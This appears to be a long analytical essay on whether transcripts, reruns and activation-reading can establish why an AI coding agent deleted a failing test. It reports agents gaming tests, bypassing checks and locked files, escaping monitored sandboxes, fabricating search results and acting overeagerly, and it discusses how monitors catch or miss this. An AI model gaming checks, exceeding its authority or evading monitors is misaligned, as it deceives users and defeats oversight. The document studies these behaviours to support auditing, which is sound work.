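Actions alone can be enough to detect misconduct that is visible in the commands. In *A False Average* (2026), an actions-only monitor flagged 37 of 38, 68 of 68 and 21 of 21 unaided hacks, at a threshold that would flag only about 5% of honest solutions. Actions alone were less reliable in AISI's December tests, where models tried to break out of a restricted environment while a monitor watched only their actions. Claude Mythos 5.2, tested with its safeguards switched off, refused to try in 64% of all runs. In the weakest environment, 45% of the attempts it did make succeeded without an alarm,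 compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网.

These studies mainly measure whether a monitor notices misconduct. A reviewer who saw only the actions in the test-suite session would easily notice the deletion, but would still have to choose between five explanations for it. For that choice, the case for reading the reasoning is stronger than the detection scores suggest, provided that the reasoning meets the conditions.

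Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now all publish some comparison of monitoring with and without the reasoning. The companies use different tasks and measures, so nobody can yet say whose models reveal the most.

### Raw reasoning and summaries

Many people who want to read the reasoning can get only a summary of it, or nothing. The same summary could fairly describe both version A and version B: "Considered the remaining failing test, noted that it was marked obsolete, and removed it."

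*Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives customers only summaries of the reasoning of its o-series and GPT-5.5 models, and that Google's Vertex service shows the raw text only in its own console. Vertex customers' software receives signatures that preserve the reasoning from one turn to the next. When AISI tested GPT-6 Astra through the interface that ordinary users have, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing in long simulated cyberattacks.

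Sources disagree about how much of Claude's reasoning Anthropic returns to customers. *Beyond Training* lists three settings (raw, summarised and omitted) and states that customers who ask for the reasoning get the raw text by default. But Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw received only summaries from Claude, and *RECAST* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned no reasoning fields. Practice may well vary by model and setting. A company that expects to audit its agents should test what its own configuration saves before it needs the record.

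Providers have reasons to withhold the text. Davies and Bearman mention that competitors could use it to train their own models, and that it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Korbak and colleagues add a reason that matters more for auditing. If users could read the reasoning, embarrassing passages would pressure developers to train it to look safe, which would make it less useful as evidence. They make no recommendation either way.

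The raw reasoning isn't easy to use either. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found long chains of thought repetitive and hard to follow, and several complained that there was no summary. Ideally, a reviewer would have both the full reasoning and a summary to guide them through it.

For now, the developer can carry out an audit that the customer can't. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra's full reasoning along with its actions. Some outsiders have access too, as when companies in METR's risk assessment shared raw chains of thought with METR under agreed terms. Davies and Bearman want developers to extend such access to governments, accredited researchers and other qualified third parties, a list that doesn't include the programmer whose test disappeared. If the provider withholds the reasoning, the programmer can still say whether the old export feature mattered, but would have to ask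 the provider whether the agent had written version A or version B.

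## The view that a log cannot settle intent without experiments on the model

Even if the provider handed over the raw reasoning and it turned out to be version A, the innocent one, people who hold the third view would not consider the agent's aim settled, because an agent that only wanted a clean run could have written the same sentences. They use the transcript to form hypotheses, then test them by running the model again under changed conditions.

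Anthropic moved towards this view in 2026, after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. In July it reported, based on the models' chain of thought, that they seemed to have mistaken those systems for part of a simulation. In September it published a longer assessment that drew on experiments, and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said.

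### One action, many aims

The 2026 essay *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that "behavior underdetermines motivation" and collects ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more harmless explanation. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 made up web search results after testers had planted defamatory material about Anthropic in the real ones. This looked like deception, but on a closer look the model seemed to have taken the material for an attack through hidden instructions, which it had learned in training to ignore.

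In another case, the model Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt to improve a second model's maths, and it often included the practice problems' answers in the prompt. It stopped when it had to state after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The essay attributes the original behaviour to poor judgement, but a model that knew it was cheating might also stop under the same requirement.

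The essay calls a bad action misalignment if the model knew it was going against the user's intent, and a mistake if the model caused harm without realising it. The deletion in the test-suite session could be either.

### Weighing the aims

A woman walking down a street stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be behaving erratically, or have changed her mind, or have posted a letter and set off on her next errand. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, use this example to explain how people infer goals. Planning leads from a goal to actions, and an observer has to work backwards. Leaving out a term for the surroundings, their rule is:

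P(aim | actions) ∝ P(actions | aim) × P(aim)

The left side is the probability of an aim given what the observer saw. It is proportional to the chance that someone with that aim would act this way, multiplied by how probable the aim was beforehand (the prior). Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives probabilities that add up to 1.

Baker and colleagues tested the rule on 16 people, who watched dots move through simple mazes and judged which of three goals each dot was heading for. When a dot went around a wall instead of through a gap in it, people thought it less likely to be heading for a goal that it could have reached more directly through the gap. The rule predicted their judgements closely. But the experimenters had told them that each dot was an alien moving towards a goal, and had marked the possible goals on the screen. The reviewer of an agent session has to list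 the possible aims first.

As an example with invented figures, suppose the reviewer of the test-suite session considers only two aims. The agent either wanted to remove a test it thought was obsolete or only wanted a pass, and the reviewer starts out 70% confident in the first. An agent that thought the test was obsolete might well have asked the user or just reported the failure, so the chance that it would delete the test is 0.2, compared with 0.6 for an agent that only wanted a pass. The reviewer then reruns the model from just before the deletion, adding a note that the test protects customer data, and the agent deletes the test anyway. The chance of this is 0.05 under the first aim and still 0.6 under the second.

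| Step | Thought the test obsolete | Only wanted a pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prior | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Chance of the deletion | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Prior × chance | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Probability after the deletion | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Chance of deleting despite the note | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Probability after the rerun | 0.06 | 0.94 |

From the log alone, the reviewer can do little better than guess which of the two aims the agent had. The rerun is much more informative. An agent that thought the test was obsolete should change course when it learns that the test protects customer data, while an agent that only wants a pass has no reason to.

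The rerun also narrows disagreement between reviewers. A more trusting reviewer, who started at 0.1 for the second aim, would reach 0.25 after the deletion and 0.80 after the rerun. If the agent had kept the test in the rerun, that would have been weaker evidence. The first reviewer's 0.56 would have dropped only to 0.35, because an agent that just wants a pass still keeps the test 40% of the time.

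The answer depends heavily on the 0.05. If an honest agent would overlook the note often enough to delete the test in 30% of reruns instead of 5%, the answer would fall from 0.94 to 0.72.

### Whether enough behaviour could settle the matter

The reviewer can't replace the invented figures with real ones just by watching the agent for longer, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. The paper is about how a machine could learn what people want, but the argument applies to any agent that makes mistakes.

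"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" splits an agent into two parts. A reward function R scores actions by how much the agent wants them, and a planner p turns those scores into choices. The planner contains all the agent's errors and biases. The agent's policy π is what it does in every possible situation. A pair (p, R) explains the behaviour if p(R) = π.

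For any policy π and any reward function R, some planner produces π when given R, because a planner can ignore R and always produce π. Someone could therefore explain the test-suite session by saying that the agent wanted the tests to fail but was very bad at making them fail.

The obvious response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the pair, and show that these absurd pairs are among the simplest:

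- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces π regardless.
- The agent wants exactly what it does at every moment, so it never makes a mistake.
- The agent wants the opposite of everything it does, and its planner always picks the worst option.

Every sensible pair (p, R) also has a counterpart (−p, −R) that is about equally simple and has the opposite goals. They argue, less formally, that a sensible account of a person is more complex than the absurd ones, because human biases take a lot of detail to describe. An observer therefore needs what they call normative assumptions, such as what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and observation alone can't supply these assumptions.

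This result is also a problem for the third view. The proof assumes the observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation, including every rerun anyone could carry out. A rerun reveals more of π but doesn't show which parts of π reflect the agent's aims and which reflect its errors. A reviewer can use a rerun to tell two aims apart only by already assuming something, for instance that the agent understands a note about customer data.

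Armstrong and Mindermann suggest other evidence of intent, using an example in which Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call. She may want his money and be judging by the cards. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. The call is consistent with both of these opposite aims. An observer could tell them apart by examining the procedure in her head, provided that its parts mean what they appear to mean. For a human player, it would also help to watch how she plays when she knows Bob's cards, though this again relies on assumptions about people. Reading a model's activations resembles the first approach, and rerunning the model resembles the second.

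The reply is that knowledge of the task supplies the missing assumptions. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. In the second case, a program learns the person's habits and errors from the known tasks and uses them to work out the goals in the rest. For example, a student who starts a paper a month early and still misses the deadline presumably didn't want to miss it, because people tend to underestimate how long work takes.

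The proof does not apply under these assumptions. On simulated navigation tasks, learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but Shah and colleagues had to use a neural network as the planner, which reduced accuracy by far more than learning the biases increased it.

A coding agent's reviewer can narrow the agent's plausible aims to a few. The user asked for passing tests and developers train agents to finish such tasks, so the reviewer need not seriously consider that the agent wanted the tests to fail. But even on practice tasks, the developer knows only what it told the agent to do, not what the agent was trying to achieve. An agent that only wants to pass the tests will behave like a conscientious one whenever honest work is the easiest way to pass.

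### Questions put to a paused transcript

Anthropic used three methods in addition to reading the transcripts. In the first, investigators cut a transcript off at a chosen point, insert a message as if a person had interrupted the session, and let the model answer. They can ask the same question at many points to see when the answer changes. In the test-suite session, a reviewer could stop just before tool call 31 and ask, "Does anything still depend on this test?"

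The wording of a question affects the model's answer. Anthropic found that "What's going on?" often drew a different response from a direct question about whether the model was connected to the real internet. It also worried about bias, since one model admitted possible harm about twice as often when told that its answer would be private. The reviewer should therefore try several wordings when asking about the deletion, including some that don't hint at wrongdoing.

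The method also depends on the model knowing why it acted and reporting it honestly. A model can give a fluent account of another model's transcript, so a convincing answer doesn't prove that the model has special access to its own reasons.

### Reruns with edited text

Resampling tests a hypothesis without asking the model to explain itself. For the deleted test, the reviewer would:

1. choose a point shortly before the deletion and run the model from there many times, unchanged, to find out how often it deletes the test anyway;
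2. change one thing, such as the comment in the test file, and run the model the same number of times;
3. have another model play the part of the tools if the reruns last more than one step;
4. have a grader, usually also a model, label each rerun by whether the agent deleted the test, and compare the two rates.

The reviewer also needs a control, because any added text can change what a model does. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) inserted a neutral sentence that named no action into models' reasoning about moves on a grid. The sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases. The reviewer therefore has to show that a note about customer data changes the model's behavior more than a neutral note of the same length does.

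Edits to the reasoning itself are harder to interpret. *Thought Branches* (2025) replaced sentences in models' reasoning in scenarios where the models might resort to blackmail. Handwritten replacements had almost no effect, and the models often ignored or quickly overrode them. Replacements that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. So if a reviewer rewrites the agent's sentence about the comment by hand and nothing changes, that is only weak evidence that the sentence didn't matter. Handwritten text can still change behavior, though. When Anthropic opened one model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, the model backed off every time.

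Anthropic lists further limits. Edited text and simulated tools can't fully reproduce the original environment, so the model may behave unusually. The reruns also begin partway through a session, so the model may be continuing what it was already doing. The investigators couldn't check all the graders' labels by hand, so they have more confidence in the difference between two conditions than in the rate for either one.

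*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes three ways an edit can mislead, all of which could arise here. The reviewer might remove the comment from the file but leave in the agent's next line of reasoning, which repeats it. The note about customer data might make the agent more cautious in general, whatever it thought of the test. Or the comment and the user's hurry might each be enough to prompt the deletion, in which case removing only one would wrongly suggest that it had no influence.

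The essay's example of a fuller investigation resembles the test-suite session. Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to a code library and save the change, but errors already in the library blocked the save. In 13% of runs, the model got around the check, against its instructions, instead of fixing the errors. It did this less often when there were fewer errors, as expected if it was avoiding work. When asked about the case in the third person, it never advised leaving the errors alone, though a model that had misunderstood the task would be expected to do so sometimes.

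The investigators then tested for concealment by letting the model choose how broadly its work would be reviewed. The model didn't choose the narrow review more often after cheating. They concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, but warned that the model might have found the test confusing or recognised it as a test.

In *Model Incrimination*, which includes the same case, investigators read the chain of thought to form hypotheses and then test them by changing the environment. Since nobody has independent knowledge of why a model acted, the investigators rely on agreement between separate experiments.

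### Reading activations

As a model processes text, it produces lists of numbers, called activations, that encode its intermediate results. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translate activations into English using two modified copies of the model. The first turns an activation h into a short description. The second uses only that description to produce ĥ, an estimate of the original activation. Training minimizes the squared difference ‖h − ĥ‖², which forces the description to carry much of the information in h. The trained pairs recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

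This objective does not require the description to be true. Given a text about a dynasty, the tool may name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such descriptions usually get the theme right even when the details are false, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring words.

Anthropic also used a simpler tool, the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a particular word, such as "perhaps". It can only score single words. The investigators treated agreement between the two tools as meaningful evidence, but even then found the results hard to interpret. A description of the model as "building a justification" could reveal a hidden motive, or it could just describe text that is plainly an argument.

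In the test-suite session, these tools would be most useful if they detected the idea of an excuse while the agent was writing version A, because that would suggest a motive the text doesn't show. It would be weak evidence that the motive caused the deletion, judging by *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), in which Karvonen, Ong and colleagues collected unexpected model behaviours, edited the prompts, and measured whether the behaviour changed. They then asked other AI agents to predict the results. Agents with access to one of three activation-reading tools did no better than agents that had only the transcript.

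The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never linked them as cause and effect. Most of the behaviours were simple, and the tools may be better at revealing what a model believed. Still, Karvonen and colleagues would treat causal claims based on the tools as only suggestive, and ideally check those claims with an experiment.

Anthropic trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. It is less certain about resampling and activations, though these newer methods have the advantage of not relying on the model's own account, which is the weak point of the other two. Because Anthropic doesn't rank experiments above reading, its position is more modest than the third view in its pure form.

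### Who can run the experiments, and what they recover

Follow-up questions and reruns require the same version of the model, which the provider may have withdrawn. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, they also require at least the full message history and a snapshot of the files. For the deleted test, the snapshot would have to show the project as it stood before tool call 31. If the agent used live websites or email, nobody can restore their exact state, so a model has to simulate their replies.

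A customer who saved all this could add the note about customer data and rerun the session. But if the provider had withheld the raw reasoning, the rerun would start from an incomplete transcript. Reading activations requires access to the model's internals, so for most commercial agents only the developer can do it. Users of several popular open models can do it with trained tools that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released. Outside investigators of a closed model need the developer's agreement. METR has such an agreement with Anthropic for the Claude incidents, initially for eight weeks.

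Even with full access, reruns show what the model tends to do, which may differ from what it did. In one of the incidents, an Anthropic research model recognised that it was attacking a real company and stopped. When Anthropic reran it from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. The original outcome therefore seems to have been lucky, and an investigator with only the reruns would have guessed it wrong.

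The same problem affects the 0.94 in the worked example, which assumes that the agent had the same aim in the rerun as in the session. Suppose instead that there is an even chance that it did, and that otherwise the agent settles on an aim afresh, with the original odds of 0.7 to 0.3. If the agent then deleted the test despite the note, the probability that it only wanted a pass in the original session would rise to about 0.80.

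How much a reviewer needs experiments depends on what they mean by intent. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* defines motivations as simple factors that help to explain a model's behaviour across many situations. On that definition, reruns are the natural way to measure motivations, and a single session is a very small sample. The definition suits a developer deciding whether to keep an agent in service. But a programmer who wants to know why the agent deleted one particular test needs an explanation of a single action, and even a hundred reruns can only make some explanations more probable than others.

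## Whether the log shows what the user wanted

The transcript of the test-suite session records the user's exact request: "Get the test suite passing so we can release today." To find out what the user wanted, the reviewer also needs to know the limits that the request leaves out. Some may appear elsewhere in the record. For the rest, the reviewer can only ask the user or judge what the agent could reasonably have assumed.

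### Why a request falls short

According to *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), people tend to leave out what seems obvious to them, even when an assistant could reasonably read the request in several ways. The programmer in a hurry to release probably never thought to mention deleted tests.

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when its words and the available context don't pick out a single intended series of actions, so the same request can be underspecified in one project and clear in another. If a project's rules forbid deleting tests, for example, it is clear that "Get the test suite passing" doesn't permit it.

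*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave agents vague instructions for deploying and running software. When agents changed the wrong thing or too much, the main cause was an unclear target. Vague wording about the goal did less harm, as long as the instructions could apply to only one target. The test-suite request states the goal fairly well but leaves the target unclear, because it doesn't say which files the agent may change.

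The lack of a question in the log is weak evidence that the agent noticed no gap in the request. In the same study, one OpenAI model asked for clarification in 31.8% of runs inside OpenAI's own coding software, but in only 10.5% inside another program, where it tended to stop without asking. *AM-Bench* (2026) found that agents seldom asked about missing constraints and complied less well when the constraints were unclear.

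*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) gives reviewers a simple way to classify how agents respond to a vague request. The agent asks for clarification, states an assumption and proceeds, or shows no sign of having noticed that the request was vague. The coding agent's closing message would fall into the last group. If it had written "I removed one test marked obsolete", the user could have objected before the release.

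Vague requests don't explain every bad result. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a model played 44 users, who put 74 web tasks into their own words. Agents that saw only the conversation met 44.1% of the requirements on average, compared with 68.9% when they received the original instructions. Requirements the user never mentioned fully explained only 17.1% of the cases in which an agent did worse. In 59.9%, the agent acted on what the user had said but misread it or carried it out badly. Making GPT-6 Astra ask at least one question before acting didn't help. In the main experiment, only 24% of the agents' questions concerned something the user had left out.

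### Other evidence in the record

Standing instructions are often the most useful evidence. Many projects keep a file of rules that the agent reads at the start of each session, such as CLAUDE.md for Anthropic's Claude Code. A rule there against deleting tests would show the reviewer what the user wanted, whether or not the agent obeyed it. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested how agents respond to such rules. They cut off 100 real coding sessions partway and had a second model continue them, playing both the user and the tools. In one scenario, the agent needed to edit a locked file. When CLAUDE.md prohibited getting around the lock, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing so entirely, but Kimi K3 kept doing so.

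Earlier sessions can show a user's habits. If the programmer accepted the removal of a similar test last month, that is some evidence that they would accept this one, provided they noticed the first removal. An approval is stronger evidence, but it covers only what the user saw when giving it. Corrections show fairly directly what a user didn't want, which is why Tang and colleagues built their study of coding sessions on them. Silence is much weaker evidence, since a user can't correct something they don't know about.

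The user's later reaction is hard to use as evidence of what they wanted. Explicit reactions are rare. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found 65 clicks on the "dislike" button in 40,000 conversations with a Chinese AI assistant. Other behaviour is more common but ambiguous, because someone who shares an answer may be pleased with it or complaining about it.

A user's reaction also depends on what they know. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the simulated users thought the agent had done what they asked in 56% of failed tasks that involved taking an action on a website, such as placing an order. The figure fell to 27% after they saw what had changed on the site. A programmer who has read only "all tests pass" likewise hasn't seen what the agent changed.

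Knowing the outcome can also change what users remember wanting, even though the outcome had no effect on what the agent knew when it acted. A reviewer who asks the user about the deletion should therefore do so before revealing the outcome, if the user doesn't already know it, and should give more weight to anything the user wrote before learning it.

### Two standards

Besides asking what this particular user meant, a reviewer can ask what an agent could reasonably have believed the user wanted. The law has long applied a version of this second standard to people who act on behalf of others.

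The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US agency law, calls the person who gives the task the principal. An agent has actual authority to do something if, at the time, it reasonably believes that the principal wants it done, and that belief fits what the principal has communicated to it through words or conduct. The principal's private wishes and later events don't count. The Restatement covers people and organisations, so applying it to software is only an analogy, though a helpful one.

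The log doesn't settle whether this user meant for the test to be deleted. The authority test is more informative. The agent had grounds for believing that the user wanted the test gone, because the user wanted a release that day and a comment in the file described the test as obsolete. But "passing" normally means repairing what fails, a test suite exists to catch problems before a release, and the agent could have asked or at least mentioned the deletion. It also matters who wrote the comment, because a comment by the user is part of what the user communicated, while one by a former colleague is evidence about the test but only weak evidence of what the user wants. I think the agent could reasonably believe that the test was obsolete, but had much weaker grounds for believing that the user wanted it deleted without being told.

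The two standards respond differently to new facts, as these invented additions to the session show:

| Added fact | What this user meant | What the agent could reasonably believe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent read a project rule against deleting tests | Almost certainly no deletion | That the user didn't want the deletion |
| The user approved a similar deletion last month, and the agent could see that session | Probably to allow it | That the user would allow it |
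| The user told a colleague, but not the agent, to keep all export tests | No deletion | No change |
| The export feature breaks and the user complains | Weak evidence against the deletion | No change |

The authority test suits logs well because the reviewer doesn't need to know the user's mind, and a complete transcript contains nearly everything the agent had to go on in that session. But the test also requires that the agent actually held the belief. An agent that wrote version B of the reasoning and used the comment as an excuse had no authority, even if a more honest agent would have had it. The reviewer still has to establish the agent's aim, which is difficult.

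Lim and Neo use a similar standard. They count an action as overeager if the agent is trying to serve the user's goals but goes beyond what a reasonable user would expect. In one of their scenarios, the user only asks questions, such as "why is this slow?", and the agent may treat the question as a request to change the code. Kimi K3 did so about twice as often as the model with the next-highest rate. Such changes would delight some users and annoy others, so the graders could mark a verdict as a tough call when an action was close to the limit of what a reasonable user would expect.

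People can apply such a standard fairly consistently. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 for a second round of labelling on 50 runs. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

### METR's scales for incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention, and scores each for overreach and deception. The overreach score reflects how far the agent "knowingly" went beyond the intended scope, for instance by breaking out of a restricted environment or using resources it wasn't meant to have. The deception score reflects what the agent did to avoid detection or conceal its actions, such as lying to the user or erasing evidence.

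Each scale has four tiers, based on the level of oversight that would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. The tiers range from staying within the task's bounds to resisting an active human investigation or an attempt to shut the agent down. Claude Opus 4.7 then chose the exact score inside the tier. Overreach scored higher if a person would have found the same actions more difficult, and deception scored higher if the conduct was more difficult to uncover reliably.

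In 25 of the incidents, METR found elements of both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so ordinary monitoring could have caught every case if anyone had applied it.

The catalogue isn't a representative sample. METR drew 18 incidents from its own capability tests, choosing the most interesting from more than 100 cases of cheating. Companies shared two anonymously, and another 24 came from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's reports on its models. A company that publishes more about its agents' misconduct will therefore appear more often. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which the catalogue supports, METR let the participating companies redact or anonymise their non-public information and withdraw without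 public notice. Opus 4.7 graded seven incidents from the report on Opus 4.7 itself, though METR publishes the individual scores, so others can check them.

The scales are useful for ranking incidents by severity, but they don't help much with the deleted test. The catalogue only includes incidents that clearly went against the user's intention, and whether the deletion did so is the point in dispute. The word "knowingly" is also a problem, because an agent that wrongly assumes it is within scope hasn't knowingly gone beyond it. In one of the Claude incidents of 2026, Opus 4.7 assumed that its target was in scope without testing the assumption. In the test-suite session, version A of the reasoning would score low on both scales, and version B would score higher but still far below most of METR's cases.

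### Judging sessions against a known goal

Researchers have measured how well reviewers who know an agent's goal can tell from a transcript whether the agent met it. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 sessions in which agents used websites. Experts read the instruction, the screenshots, the actions and the agent's reasoning, then judged whether the agent had succeeded. The researchers compared the verdicts of 12 model judges with those of the experts.

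Several studies repeated the exercise with agents that operate phones. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, tested six judging methods, each with several underlying models, on 931 sessions. *iOSWorld* (2026) and *iPrefBench* (2026) each compared a model judge with people. In *iPrefBench*, the model and the people judged each session against an explicit list of criteria.

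| Study | Agreement between people | Model judges compared with people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lù and colleagues | 89.3% | at most 69.8% of the sessions a judge passed were real successes |
| Wang and colleagues | 88.4% | 76.4% to 90.9% accuracy |
| *iOSWorld* | not comparable | 89% agreement |
| *iPrefBench* | not comparable | 97% agreement |

The table's figures for models use different measures, which makes the improvement since 2025 look larger than it is. Still, the best model judges now agree with people about as often as people agree with each other, at least when the goal is explicit.

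Lù and colleagues describe a judge that accepted an agent's false claim to have applied a search filter. Another judge approved a session in which the user had asked the agent to buy a box of cereal and the agent had only put it in the cart. In the study by Wang and colleagues, judges based on one model were too strict, often because they relied on the last screenshot and missed an earlier success. Judges based on another model were too lenient and overlooked constraints, such as a request for the nearest car park. A lenient judge might well approve the test-suite session on the basis of "411 passed".

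Model judges did far worse on side effects, which are closer to overreach, than on task success. Lù and colleagues asked whether the agent had taken unnecessary actions that could cause unintended harm. When a judge based on GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model, flagged such actions, the experts agreed only about 7% of the time. Newer models are probably better at this, but high agreement on success doesn't show that a judge can tell whether an agent stayed within scope. *EVIDENT* (2026) found that people and model judges rarely disagreed about whether an agent had completed its task, but disagreed more often about whether the evidence supported its answer.

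All these reviewers had an instruction written so that others could check it, but real requests are seldom written that way. When Li and colleagues had simulated users rate the results, only 62.7% of the fully completed tasks got the top rating, compared with 84.1% when the request was the original instruction. The automatic check also counted some agents as failing when they had done as they were told. In 11.2% of the cases in which an agent did worse, it had stopped because the user wanted a draft or a chance to review, which was clear from the conversation.

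The simulated users were themselves a language model, so their ratings show that completion and satisfaction can differ, but not how often they do among real people. Hong and colleagues studied real users, but of a chat assistant. They gave models 2,000 conversations, half with an answer the user had liked and half with one the user had disliked, and asked which was which. The best model without special training, Claude Opus 4.7, was right 75.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It recognised 89.1% of the liked answers but only 61.5% of the disliked ones. A model trained on about 17,000 real reactions recognised 72.4% of the disliked answers. Asking models to work out what kind of person the user was before judging also helped, by an average of 4.5 percentage points. A dislike may reflect a long-winded answer more than a misread request, so the comparison with agents is loose.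 Even so, predicting a real person's reaction seems considerably harder than checking a written goal.

### Recording intent beforehand

If the instruction has too little detail, the user could record more before the agent starts. The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, does this for purchases with mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised. A user who is present for the purchase signs the exact contents of the cart and the price. A user who wants the agent to buy something later signs an intent mandate in advance. This mandate can list permitted sellers and set an expiry time, and it includes a plain-language description of the purchase, which the agent drafts and the user confirms.

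Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose something broader, in a draft submitted to the IETF that lapsed on 19 November 2026 unless they renewed it. They would link four kinds of record through a shared identifier:

- interaction records, with the user's prompts, approvals and refusals;
- action records, which capture each action at the point where it takes effect;
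- delegation records, which show who passed authority to whom, and with what limits;
- authorisation records, which show each change in what the agent may do.

An auditor could then reconstruct what the agent was allowed to do at any moment, and compare its actions with that permission and the user's stated intent. In this design, outside tools and services also keep their own records, because the agent is under examination and its own account isn't enough. Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design can't handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or collusion among everyone involved.

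A signature proves who agreed to a text and when, but it doesn't make the text any clearer. An intent mandate that asks for "comfortable running shoes" is hardly less vague once the user signs it. A signed cart leaves little to interpret because the user has looked at the actual purchase, a step that an intent mandate lets the user skip. The equivalent for a coding agent would be for the user to approve every change before the agent makes it, which gives up much of the benefit of delegating.

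Permissions have a similar weakness. The draft's example lets an agent write to a calendar. In the test-suite case, the equivalent would be permission to write to the project's files, which would also allow the deletion. The programmer would have had to think of the deletion in advance to rule it out, and people leave out what seems obvious.

Agents stay within limits more often when the limits are written down. *Overeager Coding Agents* compared runs of the same tasks with and without a statement of what the user had authorised. The share of runs with out-of-scope actions was 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points higher without the statement, depending on the model. The study also warns that agents given such a statement may just check their actions against it instead of working out the limits for themselves. If so, a mandate that doesn't mention tests could make an agent less careful with them.

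A mandate therefore works best for limits that someone can state in advance, such as a maximum price, a list of permitted sellers or a rule that some changes need approval. For those limits, it gives the reviewer evidence from before the outcome was known, which the authority test requires. The reviewer still has to interpret everything else.

### Traces without an instruction

Some investigators do not have the user's instructions. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published five *Incident Investigations* in September and October 2026, some by volunteers. The investigations start from traces that agents leave on the public internet, including several on urlquery, a service that scans web addresses.

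In one case, two automated workflows used public web services to analyse a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner, and one of them split its code across 42 web addresses. The investigators identified the task, a question from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, but not the model or its operator. In another case, agents searched for historical newspapers in five archives, and again the model and the operator were unknown.

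This is the reverse of the test-suite problem. Transluce can sometimes infer the goal from the actions, since few people would need the answer to that particular exam question for any other reason. It can't tell whether the operator told the agent to use other people's services, forbade it, or never thought about it. The investigators can still judge the conduct against the interests of outsiders. For instance, they found that several models tried to get past bot checks during benchmark runs, and those checks are there to keep automated visitors out, whatever the operator wanted. But the investigators need some record of what the operator said to apply the authority test or work out what the user meant.

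### Evidence that would settle the question

None of these experiments compares a reviewer's verdict with what real users of agents wrote down in advance. A fairly inexpensive study could make this comparison. Before a session, users would answer a list of concrete questions that the agent and the reviewers never see, such as "May the agent delete a test marked obsolete?" or "May it install new software?" The list would have to cover much of what agents do, and some users should get it only after the session, because answering it first might change how they phrase their requests.

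Reviewers would then read the transcript up to each relevant action and predict the user's answer. They would separately judge whether the agent could reasonably have believed it had permission. To measure the effect of hindsight, the researchers could ask the users again after telling a random half of them that the action had caused a problem.

If reviewers predicted the sealed answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as people agree on whether an agent met a written goal, logs would be a good guide to what users want. If reviewers did much worse but still agreed with one another about what the agent could reasonably have believed, they could use logs to justify a verdict on the agent's authority, but would have to ask the user what the user had wanted.

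## Whether the log shows what caused each action

The log of the test-suite session shows that the agent read the "obsolete" comment just before it deleted the test, but not whether the comment influenced the deletion. Investigators of hacked computers and curators of scientific data faced this problem long before it arose with AI agents, and developed ways to record provenance, meaning where something came from and what it depended on.

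### Provenance records and backward tracing

The World Wide Web Consortium published its provenance standard, PROV, in 2013. PROV has three basic classes. An entity is a thing, such as a file or a message. An activity is something that happens, such as a tool call. An agent is whoever or whatever bears responsibility, so in PROV's sense the user, the coding agent and the author of the comment are all agents. Named relations connect them:

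| Relation | What it links | Example from the test-suite session |
| --- | --- | --- |
| used | an activity to its input | tool call 30 used the test file |
| wasGeneratedBy | an entity to the activity that produced it | result 30 to tool call 30 |
| wasDerivedFrom | an entity to an earlier entity | result 30 to the test file |
| wasInformedBy | an activity to another whose output it used | tool call 31 to the model run that wrote the command |
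| wasAssociatedWith | an activity to a responsible agent | tool call 31 to the coding agent |
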